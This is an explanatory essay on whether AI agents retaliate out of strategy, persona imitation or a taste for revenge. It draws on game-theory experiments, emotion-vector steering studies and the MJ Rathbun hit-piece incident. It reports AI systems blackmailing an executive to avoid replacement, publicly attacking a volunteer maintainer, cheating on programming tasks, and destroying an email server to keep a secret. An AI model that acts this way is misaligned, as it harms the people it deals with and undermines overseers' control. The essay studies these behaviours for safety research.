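A language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text, and its maker usually trains it further to act as a helpful assistant. Researchers can come closer to removing an emotion from a language model than from a person, because they can read and change the numbers inside the model while it runs. But it has learned from human writing, which includes both stories about angry people taking revenge and explanations of tit for tat. A model that retaliates might therefore be working out which action gets the best result, following a strategy described in its training text, or imitating an angry person.

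### Grudges in repeated games

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, along with tit for tat, grim trigger and other standard programs. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier examples, with 3 each for mutual cooperation. Before each move, the models saw the rules, the history of the match and the chance that the game would end after any round. They had to give a reason for each choice. Players that scored well got more copies in the next phase.

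The chance that the game ends after each round discounts future payoffs. If that chance is 10% or 25%, the next round is worth 0.9 or 0.75 times as much as the present one, which is enough for the threat of retaliation to deter defection. If it is 75%, the next round is worth only 0.25 times as much. Even grim trigger, which responds to one defection by defecting forever, needs at least 0.5 to deter defection, so self-interested players should defect.

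| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini adjusted its play in line with the theory, and in the shortest games it grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated more in those games than in any others and died out. Gemini's defections there were hardly retaliation, since it defected whatever its partner did. GPT-4o mini never defected first, but it retaliated in five of the six cases where a partner had exploited it and the game continued.

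Another tournament, with a 10% chance of ending, added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The models differed greatly in how they treated a partner who had defected against them. They also differed in how soon they returned to cooperation after defecting themselves, and together these two rates determine how much a partner loses by defecting. Suppose that a partner defects once and then always cooperates, and that the model responds only to the last round. If the model forgives with probability *f* and stops retaliating with probability *r* in each later round, the partner's expected loss is

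3 × 0.9(1 − *f*) / (1 − 0.9(1 − *r*)).

| Model | Forgave a defection (*f*) | Resumed cooperation after defecting (*r*) | Partner's loss from defecting once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 32% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% | 10.1 |

A defector gains 2, so on these figures a player gains overall by exploiting Claude 3 Haiku but not the others. GPT-4o mini forgave almost half of all defections, but when it retaliated, it typically continued for about three rounds, compared with about six for Gemini. Claude 3 Haiku still finished with more copies than GPT-4o mini, perhaps because these players cooperated so often that few exploited it.

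All the models received the same prompts, so the differences between them must come mostly from their training. Payne and Alloui-Cros also argue that the models' written reasons helped determine their moves, since the reasons often mentioned the opponent's likely strategy and the length of the game. But a model can mention a fact without acting on it. In one of the shortest games, GPT-4o mini wrote that the match had a 75% chance of ending and then cooperated to build trust. Fish and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that reasons matter, because they replaced the reasoning of pricing models and observed the effect.

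Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small, cheap models that their makers have since replaced. In February 2026 Payne reported on more capable models in simulated international crises. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) says of that study that three leading models, including one of Anthropic's, used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the crises and never chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw. These results make it doubtful that newer models are generally more forgiving, although escalating a crisis isn't always retaliation.

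### Punishing the wrong players

Punishment by a model can look like revenge without being a response to any harm. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested models in a public goods game with groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and each token in the common pool paid 0.4 tokens to every member. In one version, players then saw the contributions and could anonymously spend 1 token to take 3 from another member.

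The chance to punish raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens when people play this game, but it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens when the models played. The models were all from the Qwen 2.5 family, which Alibaba has since replaced, and had between half a billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table shows how much more punishment a player received for each extra token contributed. A positive figure means that the models punished generous players more than free riders.

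| Parameters | Round 1 | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.41 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | −0.54 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | −0.30 | −0.25 |

Some people punish generous players too, and one explanation is that free riders are retaliating against the cooperators who punished them. This can't explain why the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters punished generous players in the first round, when nobody had punished anyone yet. Those players had only helped the others, so there was no harm to retaliate for. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, which could be retaliation for free riding.

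Teo also checked whether models that were punished in one round punished more in the next. The correlation was close to zero at every size, between −0.13 and 0.12, and Teo takes this as a sign that the models did not retaliate. But Teo's printed prompt for punishment decisions lists only the current round's contributions. If the models were given nothing else at that point, they had no record of earlier punishment to respond to, and the result is little evidence of whether they would retaliate if the prompt included one.

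The word "punishment" doesn't seem to have triggered the models' behavior. Teo offered them the same choice under the names "deduction", "fee" and "points", and no name had a consistent effect on contributions. But the models' choice of targets varied a good deal with both the wording and the size of the model, so Teo says others need to replicate that finding.

### Asking a model how it feels

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, looked for a link between emotion and punishment. They compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 people in a third-party punishment game, in which a player pays to punish someone who wronged another person. This isn't retaliation, because the punisher wasn't harmed, but people often attribute both to anger. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all of which newer models have surpassed. Each agent played one human participant,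 based on that person's age, gender and questionnaire scores.

In each of 60 trials, one player divided 30 points with another, either equally or by keeping up to 20. An observer with 10 points could then reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The number of points the observer had to give up to do this varied from 0 to 9. The observer rated its emotion before and after deciding, on one scale from unpleasant to pleasant and another from calm to aroused.

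Agents that reported more unpleasant emotions after an unequal split punished more. With cost held constant, the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3. It was only −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. After punishing, all the models except GPT-3.5 also reported a greater improvement in mood than people did.

People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped at a slightly unequal split of 16 to 14 and then stayed high. Higher costs reduced their punishment less than people's, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models put emotion before cost. They also mention a simpler explanation, that the models had nothing at stake, whereas participants could exchange their points for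 a little money.

To test whether emotion was causing the punishment, Liu and colleagues repeated the game without asking about emotions. Agents and people punished more when they had to report an emotion. The difference was larger for three of the models than for people, and about the same for o3-mini. Liu and colleagues infer that the models' decisions may arise from "an intermediate emotional state" rather than a fixed rule.

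The experiment shows that the question has an effect, but it doesn't show how. A language model bases each word on all the text so far, including its own answers. Once an agent has reported a very unpleasant emotion, it is continuing a text in which someone has just expressed outrage at an injustice, and in human writing punishment often follows such outrage. The question may also imply that emotion should influence the model's choice. Either effect could increase punishment even if the model had no state resembling anger before the question.

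It is also possible that such a state existed and that the question made it more influential. Liu and colleagues had some people solve a maths problem on the same grid instead of rating their emotions, and these people punished less than those who rated emotions. The main text reports this comparison only for people. It would not have settled the matter for models anyway, because a maths answer doesn't add a declaration of outrage to the text the model reads. Researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to learn what precedes the declaration.

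### Finding an emotion and turning it up

As a model reads or writes, each of its layers turns every word into a long list of numbers, called activations. Many concepts have a direction, which is a characteristic way these numbers shift when the concept is relevant. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026) describes a search for the directions of emotion concepts in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers chose 171 words for emotions, had the model write short stories about characters who felt each one, and recorded its activations as it read the stories back. The pattern characteristic of an emotion is its emotion vector.

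A simplified example with two numbers per word shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activations average (3, 1) in stories about anger and (1, 1) in other stories. The difference is (2, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives the "anger" vector (1, 0). Steering means adding some of this vector to the activations while the model works. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), an October paper on steering an AI agent in this way, scales the addition to the size of the activations:

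new activations = *h* + *s* × |*h*| × *v*,

where *h* is the original list, |*h*| its length, *v* the emotion vector and *s* the strength of steering. If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5, and steering towards anger at a strength of 0.1 changes it to (3.5, 4). The paper counts a vector as functional only if adding it changes what the model does.

Anthropic's vectors responded to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to a dangerous level, with the rest of the message unchanged. The "angry" vector became active when a user asked for help to keep young people on low incomes spending money. Anthropic calls these patterns functional emotions and does not claim that the model feels anything.

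The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, including the emotions of a fictional character, and do not track a lasting mood. A person can stay angry for years, but a model would probably need a record of the offence in the text it was working from to hold a grudge. That record could bring the "angry" pattern back each time the model processed it.

### Using a secret or spilling it

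Anthropic used the vectors in a test where the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed someone in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does so.

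Activation of the "desperate" vector rose as the model considered how little time it had and decided on blackmail. Steering towards "desperate" increased the blackmail rate, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased the rate, as if the model were less hesitant. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased it too, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of threatening to do so.

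Blackmail is a threat, and the secret is useful to the blackmailer only while it stays secret. The executive can prevent the harm by giving in, just as A in the taking game can avoid retaliation by not taking. The model hurt the executive by telling everyone at once, but it gave up its means of influencing him.

Exposing the executive immediately, rather than blackmailing him first, makes sense only if the agent cares more about hurting him than about avoiding replacement. Suppose that avoiding replacement is worth *V* to the agent, hurting the executive is worth *v*, and the executive gives in to blackmail with probability *p*. If he refuses, the agent exposes him. Blackmail is then worth *pV* + (1 − *p*)*v*, and immediate exposure is worth *v*. Exposure is better only if *v* is greater than *V*, however likely the blackmail is to succeed.

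This suggests that anger can make threats effective only when it is moderate. In the theory that anger helps, a desire for revenge is useful because the angry person strikes only if the threat fails. Someone so angry that they would rather strike than get a concession has no reason to offer to hold back, and so gives the other side no reason to behave better.

Blackmail is an imperfect comparison with revenge, though, because the assistant is trying to prevent a replacement that has not yet happened. Exposing the executive without making a demand is closer to revenge, but it could still have been strategic if the model predicted that a scandal would remove him and stop the replacement. Strong steering may also have made the model worse at planning ahead, in which case it gave up its leverage out of confusion rather than a wish to hurt him.

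### Does the push have to be emotional?

A test on another model shows how easily steering can mislead. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a case study on the forum LessWrong, used Gemma 3 12B, a Google model that anyone can run. Blackmail again meant using an executive's affair to avoid replacement. The researcher derived a single direction from 20 pairs of sentences, with each pair describing the same situation in a desperate and a calm way. The researcher also steered with random directions of the same size and checked whether the answers still made sense.

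| Steering | Blackmail | Answers that made sense |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, double strength | 0% | 73% |
| Calm | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, double strength | 0% | 7% |
| Random, double strength | 0% | 0% |

Random steering eliminated blackmail, but the last column shows that it also reduced the model's answers to nonsense. The calm direction was more specific, ending blackmail at the same strength while leaving most answers intelligible. Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs, so the rise from 67% to 80% under desperation amounts to two or three runs and could easily be chance. The fall to 13% under weaker calm steering is much less likely to be chance, although the researcher didn't test a random direction at that strength for comparison.

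Emotion vectors have had less predictable effects in smaller models. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered more than 20 models, most with 4 billion parameters or fewer, from families such as Llama 3.2, Qwen and Gemma 3. They derived the vectors from people's descriptions of events that had made them feel emotions such as anger, happiness and sadness, and had the models play seven kinds of game. They measured how far steering moved the models' choices, as a share of the possible range, and how far it moved them in the direction predicted by research on people.

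Steering with emotion vectors often changed models' choices a great deal, but random vectors changed them about as much. With reasoning switched on, emotion vectors moved the smallest Llama model's choices by 39% of the range on average, and random vectors moved them by 40%. Both kinds of vector moved the choices of the Gemma model with 4 billion parameters by about 25%. In some models, emotion vectors moved choices closer to the human pattern than random vectors did. They moved the Llama model's choices 6% of the range towards that pattern, compared with less than 1% for random vectors. Neither kind moved the Gemma model's choices in a consistent direction.

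The models' choices matched people's most clearly when they were responders in the ultimatum game. Steering moved one small Qwen model's choices by 32% of the range in the expected direction, but it had almost no such effect on Gemma. The same emotion may therefore influence punishment in one model and not in another. The vectors may also have captured the emotions poorly. When Lin and colleagues steered Qwen models towards fear and then asked which emotion they had, "fear" was the most likely answer at no more than 7 of the 88 layers they tried. For anger, it was at most 29 layers.

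Reasoning before answering increased the effect of steering in 18 of 23 models, and among Qwen's reasoning models, longer reasoning was associated with larger changes. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early bias has more chances to build up when a model reasons for longer. These results count against the idea that deliberation naturally calms an emotional impulse in a model.

### Forgiving words and unforgiving choices

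Steering can also change a model's language without changing its behaviour to match. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) made a "forgiveness" vector for a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. They had the model answer the same questions when told to be forgiving and when told to be unforgiving, then averaged the difference in its activations. They then steered the model in several games that began with a wrong, and GPT-4.1 mini rated how forgiving each answer sounded.

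Stronger steering towards forgiveness made the model's answers sound more forgiving in every game, but in three kinds of game it made the choices less forgiving. One was a trust game, in which the model could send up to $100 to a partner who had kept everything the last time. Without steering, the model tended to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and stress what it might gain by investing. Under strong steering, it wrote about gradually rebuilding confidence and sent only about $30.

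The model may pay an unreliable partner little out of prudence rather than a grudge, so this game is a poor test of forgiveness. A better test is another of the three games, in which the other player had taken $15 too much from a shared pool and the model could pay $5 to make that player lose $15. Paying would not recover any money, and the game had no later round in which the punishment could deter the other player. In this game too, steering the model towards forgiveness made its words kinder but its choices harsher.

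Sun and Zhang did succeed in steering the same model towards altruism, which raised the average amount it gave away unconditionally in a game from $15 to $55 out of $100. But a researcher who judged the forgiveness experiments by the model's words would have got the direction of the effect wrong. The same caution applies to agents that report outrage before punishing, as in *Outraged AI*.

### Emotions or situations?

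An emotion vector may represent something other than an emotion, even if it reliably changes behaviour. Peiris argues that the vectors could represent situations, such as having few options left or a clear way forward. People describe situations in emotional language, so stories about desperate characters are also about people running out of options, and a vector extracted from those stories would reflect both the emotion and the situation.

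Peiris bases the argument largely on Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model in April 2026. The report gives mixed evidence on whether unpleasant emotions lead to bad behaviour. When the model failed repeatedly at a task, its "desperate" vector rose, then fell once the model found a way to cheat. But in another set of tests, steering towards positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, while steering towards negative emotions made it stop and think. Steering towards "perfectionist", a character trait rather than an emotion, had the same restraining effect as steering towards "paranoid".

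These results count against the expectation that negative emotions make models aggressive, the way anger makes people punish more. They count less against the view that models have different kinds of functional emotions, since fear and anger also affect people differently. Peiris replies that this makes the view hard to refute. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" also made it cheat more on programming tasks, sometimes in calm and methodical prose, and Peiris thinks that real desperation would have shown. This argument is weaker, because people can also act out of desperation while appearing composed.

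The "anger" vector might represent a character who has been wronged and is about to hit back, without representing anger separately from that situation. It could still meet the definition of a functional emotion if it made the model retaliate as an angry person would. But if the situation drives the behaviour, steering the model towards calm might soften its language without preventing it from retaliating as wronged characters do in the stories in its training data.

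## How could one tell strategy from a taste for revenge in an AI agent?

The blackmail tests used a fictional company and executive. In February 2026, an AI agent attacked a real person who had turned down its work, and people still disagree about why.

The target was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python plotting library. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own from somebody's computer. It had proposed a small change to matplotlib's code that made one operation 36% faster by its own measurements. Shambaugh closed the proposal on 11 February. The project requires a human to take responsibility for new code, and he had reserved this task as practice for newcomers.

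The agent then searched Shambaugh's record, found that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed improvement from him, and published a post of about 1,100 words calling him a hypocrite. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's account, describes how the agent accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as fact. The agent also linked to the post from the closed proposal. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent. It later apologised, but the post stayed up and the agent went on offering code to other projects.

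### How much did the agent do by itself?

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days later. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator mostly sent replies of five to ten words, often telling the agent to respond to people without asking first. They denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and told the agent to "act more professional" only after it reported that people were reacting badly.

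An OpenClaw agent takes its personality from a text file called SOUL.md, which the operator and the agent can both edit. The version the operator disclosed called the agent a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and not to let humans or AI bully it, but also not to be an asshole. The operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared. A person probably wrote the misspelled ones, but others resemble AI writing, and the standard version of the file invites the agent to revise it.

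Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. Much of his evidence is about timing. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, a period that included the proposal, the attack and the apology. The research and the long posts also came too quickly for a person working by hand. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but the activity would have looked much the same if the operator had sent one short message telling the agent to retaliate.

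### Four explanations of the attack

Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code. A second post by the agent, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), gives this some support because it includes plans for influencing people. It describes the attack under the heading "Counterattack" and lists what the agent would do next: watch how Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document further incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

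The attack was a poor way to get one piece of code accepted, though. The agent published it at once instead of threatening to, and did not offer to withdraw it in return for a review, so Shambaugh had little reason to change his mind. The attack makes more sense as strategy if it was aimed at other maintainers who might later reject an agent's code, much as the chain store fights one rival to deter the next.

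If the agent instead had a lasting preference for harming those who wronged it, we would expect it to have attacked Shambaugh again or gone after others who stood in its way. It had the opportunity. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) reports that the same account submitted code to SymPy, a mathematics library, whose contributors recognised it and flagged it on their mailing list. Shambaugh knows of no other attacks. That counts against a lasting preference, but only moderately, because the operator had by then told the agent to behave. In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent pointed out that this guidance came after the incident.

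It is also unclear where such a preference could have been stored. The operator switched between models from several companies, and each session started with only the agent's files as memory. A grudge could have lasted between sessions only through a tendency those models shared or a written record. The agent did write "Fight back" in its list of lessons, which might have preserved a grudge if the agent later reread the list.

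A third possibility is that the model was imitating how people write about grievances. The attack resembles many human posts about gatekeeping, including its speculation about the other person's insecurity. Imitation also fits the quick apology, since people often apologise after a public outburst. But people also write polite appeals after a rejection, so imitation alone does not explain why the agent wrote an attack.

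The persona in SOUL.md may explain that. The file described the agent as brilliant and included an instruction not to back down, and Shambaugh had turned the agent away for being an AI. The blogger Theahura, in *Tech Things*, notes that the file was tame and that nobody had told the agent to be malicious. This is a fair reason not to blame the operator for everything, but a persona can make an attack more likely even if it includes no instruction to attack.

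The persona and imitation together seem the best explanation, because they account for the tone, the timing and the apology without assuming that the agent wanted anything for long. The agent's stated plans could also reflect strategy, since a model playing a combative character may plan as that character would. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to replay the rejection many times with the same models and different versions of the file.

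### How training could produce a taste for revenge

Even if Rathbun had no taste for revenge, training might give one to another agent. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes four ways this could happen. The paper calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other people's or agents' wishes as an end in itself. Vengefulness is spite aimed at those who seem to have wronged the agent or broken a norm.

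Training that rewards high payoffs can favour a taste for revenge if agents train together and learn to predict each other. Such a taste commits an agent to retaliating, so others leave it alone. Evolution can favour a taste for revenge for the same reason.

Training that rewards agents for doing better than others can also produce spite, because wanting the other agent to lose then leads directly to a high reward. If B lets a theft go in the taking game, A ends with 4 and B with −4, so B is 8 behind. If B hits back, A ends with −2 and B with −5, so B is only 3 behind. An agent rewarded for its own score should let the theft go, but one rewarded for the difference between the scores gains 5 by hitting back, even if the two never meet again.

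An agent might also learn a taste for revenge from people. If it trains on examples from someone who often retaliates without benefit, it could match the examples by acquiring that person's wish to retaliate. Systems that infer what people want from their choices could likewise infer that this person wants to retaliate.

The remaining route is faulty generalisation, in which an agent learns to retaliate where doing so benefits it, then also retaliates in situations where it doesn't. Macé and colleagues compare this with people who take revenge far beyond what deterrence requires. Their most extreme example is the belief that sinners deserve eternal torment.

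### Punishments that never happen in training

Training normally corrects behaviour that lowers an agent's score, but only if the behaviour occurs. Macé and colleagues point out that training therefore doesn't correct a perfect deterrent. Suppose that agents learn to cooperate because each follows grim trigger, a strategy that punishes a single defection permanently. Once they all cooperate, nobody sets off the punishment, so its harshness never lowers anyone's score.

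The average loss from a punishment is the chance of an offence multiplied by what the punisher loses in responding. Here is an example with a mild punishment that costs the punisher 1 unit and a harsh one that costs 1,000:

| How often an offence occurs | Average loss, mild punishment | Average loss, harsh punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Once in a million encounters | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
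| Once in a hundred encounters | 0.01 | 10 |

If training resembles either of the first two rows, it hardly distinguishes the two agents. If conditions after release resemble the last row, perhaps because other systems make mistakes or don't know about the threat, the harsh agent and everyone it punishes do badly. Macé and colleagues add that a plain desire to punish may be simpler than a calculation of when punishment is useful, and training may favour the simpler one.

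*The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025), a study of uncooperative AI agents, contains a threat of this kind. Its top-ranked punishment plan warns the other agents that if anyone exceeds a limit of 8 units of a resource, the planner will use 40 units in every later turn. The plan scored 0.95 for deterrence and only 0.47 for utility, and the high deterrence score does not show that any agent could bear the losses from carrying out the threat.

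The obvious remedy is to make offences happen during training, as random price changes did for Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs. Macé and colleagues suggest searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful responses, scoring agents on their own results instead of their rank, and filtering the human examples. They are not confident that this would work on an AI system whose goals had already gone wrong. But they think it is worth trying, because agents tend to protect their preferences, so a preference that forms in training could last.

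### Tests that separate the motives

A researcher can change what retaliation achieves and see whether an agent still retaliates. The predictions below assume that the agent has been harmed, that it must give something up to retaliate, and that nobody else is watching unless stated otherwise.

| Change | If retaliation is strategic | If the agent has a taste for revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will ever learn of the punishment | It stops | It continues |
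| Both sides know this is the last round | It stops | It continues |
| The offender can lose something but can no longer act | It stops | It continues |
| Punishing becomes more expensive | It stops when the price exceeds the future benefit | It stops when the price exceeds the value of the harm itself |
| A cheaper method would prevent the next offence | The agent uses that method | The agent may still hit back |

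The price test needs care, because both kinds of agent buy less punishment when it costs more. In the repeated taking game, a strategic B would pay up to 4δ/(1 − δ) to hit back, because that is what it would lose later by doing nothing. If B also values hitting back at *v* for its own sake, the limit rises to *v* + 4δ/(1 − δ). With *v* at 3, the highest prices that B would pay are:

| Discount factor (δ) | Strategy alone | Strategy and a taste for revenge |
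|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 39 |

To measure an agent's taste for revenge, a researcher can set δ = 0, so that the agent has no future to protect, and see how much it will still give up to retaliate as the required sacrifice rises. A researcher who ran this test only at δ = 0.9 would learn little, because a strategic agent could also give up a great deal.

If an agent is imitating others or playing a persona, its behavior depends on how the situation is described, so there is no fixed pattern to look for. An experimenter can detect this by changing the wording while keeping every payoff the same. If the agent retaliates when its instructions describe a proud programmer but not when they describe a patient clerk, the persona explains much of the retaliation.

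### What researchers have tried on AI systems

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) reports the closest experiment to a test of hidden punishment. Language-model agents saw another agent behave selfishly and could pay to punish it. When others could observe their decision, 64.8% punished, compared with 48.9% when the decision was private. But these agents were punishing on someone else's behalf, and privacy removed the chance to look trustworthy, which is a different benefit from deterring an attacker. The 48.9% who punished in private are not evidence of a taste for revenge. In the same study, agents without individual personas punished every time, so the personas that researchers write can matter more than the audience.

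*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) comes closer to testing the last round. Two agents each choose an amount, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the first earns *x*₁(15 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), so a higher amount from either agent reduces the other's earnings. Their combined earnings are highest when both choose 3.75. In round 6 the experimenters forced one agent's amount up to 5.625, and the other agent responded with 5. When the experimenters lowered the forced amount to 2.5 in the next round, the other agent returned to 3.75.

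The study describes this as retaliation followed by forgiveness. The most profitable answer to 5.625 would have been about 4.69, so by choosing 5 the agent gave up roughly 0.1 in profit and reduced its opponent's profit by about 1.8. That looks like punishment at little loss to itself, but 5 is also what both agents would choose in the equilibrium of a single round, so the agent may just have stopped cooperating.

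Its final round is more informative. One agent had raised its amount to 4.5 in round 9, and the other then played 5.25, the most profitable response. It gave up no profit to harm its partner, as the strategic explanation predicts. This single demonstration, which involved a mild offence, shows that a model can behave this way but doesn't establish that models usually do.

Agents in other experiments also mentioned the future in their written reasoning. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), one agent stopped contributing to a common pool in the last round because nobody could punish it afterwards. Another decided against punishing anyone to avoid starting a cycle of retaliation. Neither case tests revenge, because the first agent was not responding to a wrong and the second had seen everyone contribute.

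Liu and colleagues varied how many points a player had to give up to punish someone in their third-party game, but points may be worth nothing to a model. A better version would require the model to give up something it demonstrably pursues in other tasks, and would vary whether it expected to meet the offender again.

Researchers do not seem to have published a test in which the offender has been disabled or the agent has an easier way to deter it. Both conditions would be simple to set up. For example, an agent that had lost files to another agent could choose between deleting that agent's files and changing a password. The experimenter could then repeat the choice after permanently shutting down the other agent but leaving its files in place.

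In describing its own search for bad behaviour, Anthropic warns that a model may act differently if it recognises an evaluation, and that rates of misbehaviour depend on how closely a scenario fits the model. Recognition is a particular problem for tests of whether a model will punish in secret. A model that suspects researchers are watching has no reason to think its punishment is hidden, so even a vengeful one might behave well for strategic reasons.

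Looking inside the model could help, but emotion vectors alone do not identify a motive. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), steering models towards pain made them choose to delete a user's photos rather than do nothing in 75% of cases, compared with none without steering. It also raised the rate at which they chose to delete their own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from 5% to 75%, a choice that can hardly be revenge on someone else.

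### Should developers build agents that retaliate?

An agent that never retaliates is easy to exploit, but one with a taste for revenge will retaliate even when doing so achieves nothing. A taste for revenge can also make agreement harder.

Suppose that two agents must divide 100 units, and that a fight would leave each with 30 on average. Without spite, either would accept any share of at least 30. Now suppose that each also loses *s* for every unit the other receives. Accepting a share *x* is better than fighting if

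*x* − *s*(100 − *x*) ≥ 30 − 30*s*,

so each needs at least (30 + 70*s*)/(1 + *s*).

| Spite (*s*) | Least that each would accept | Shares for the first agent that both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 43.3 to 56.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 only |
| 1.5 | 54 | None |

At 1.5, the two fight and destroy a total of 40 units, although both know exactly what they will lose by fighting. A vengeful agent would bargain normally until it took offence, and a misunderstanding could be enough to move it to a lower row of the table.

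A developer might be tempted to make an agent spiteful because spite can get it a better deal. In the same calculation, if only the first agent is spiteful, with *s* at 0.5, the acceptable range runs from 43.3 to 70, and its midpoint rises from 50 to 56.7. Macé and colleagues take seriously the possibility that an AI system that shares human values might get worse deals if others see that it is less spiteful. They expect this effect to be small, because other agents may not know what the system wants or may have already made their own commitments. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

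The benefits of punishing also depend on whether the other side learns from it. Models differ in this, so a developer cannot assume that retaliation will teach another AI system to cooperate. In a public goods game reported in *Bias Cascade* (2026), punishment raised contributions in every run, and they stayed higher without further punishment. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible, by as much as 53% of what each player had to spend.

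A strategic agent that can refuse further dealings seems a better design than either extreme, though refusal won't stop someone who exploits it once and leaves. For those cases, a developer could give the agent a fixed, public rule for punishment that limits the damage, or leave punishment to people and courts. Macé and colleagues have not settled which punishments an agent should be able to use, but they want a policy that still deters without reinforcing vengefulness.

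For an agent like Rathbun, the case for retaliation is very weak. It could have appealed to the other maintainers with almost no effort, and the person it harmed was a volunteer applying his project's rules. Its operator did not bear the consequences either. Manita and Amari quote a discussion in which a member of the SymPy community said that when an agent acts alone, "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing".

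### Danger without hostility

An AI system could do serious harm without being vengeful, conscious or wanting to hurt anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that asking whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question. A system might seek resources or resist interruption because doing so helps it finish a task. People can also misuse a system that works as intended, and competition can lead companies to release one without adequate safeguards.

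Retaliation doesn't require hostility. The motive may make no difference to a victim, but it does affect what would prevent the next attack. A strategic agent might stop if attacking no longer worked. A vengeful one might need retraining, and one whose combative persona is set by a text file might need only a different file.

Tests for revenge would also miss some dangerous agents. Bau Lab (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw, the software Rathbun used, and one of them destroyed its own email server to protect a secret. All five tests could have found no taste for revenge in that agent, because it was not trying to punish anyone.
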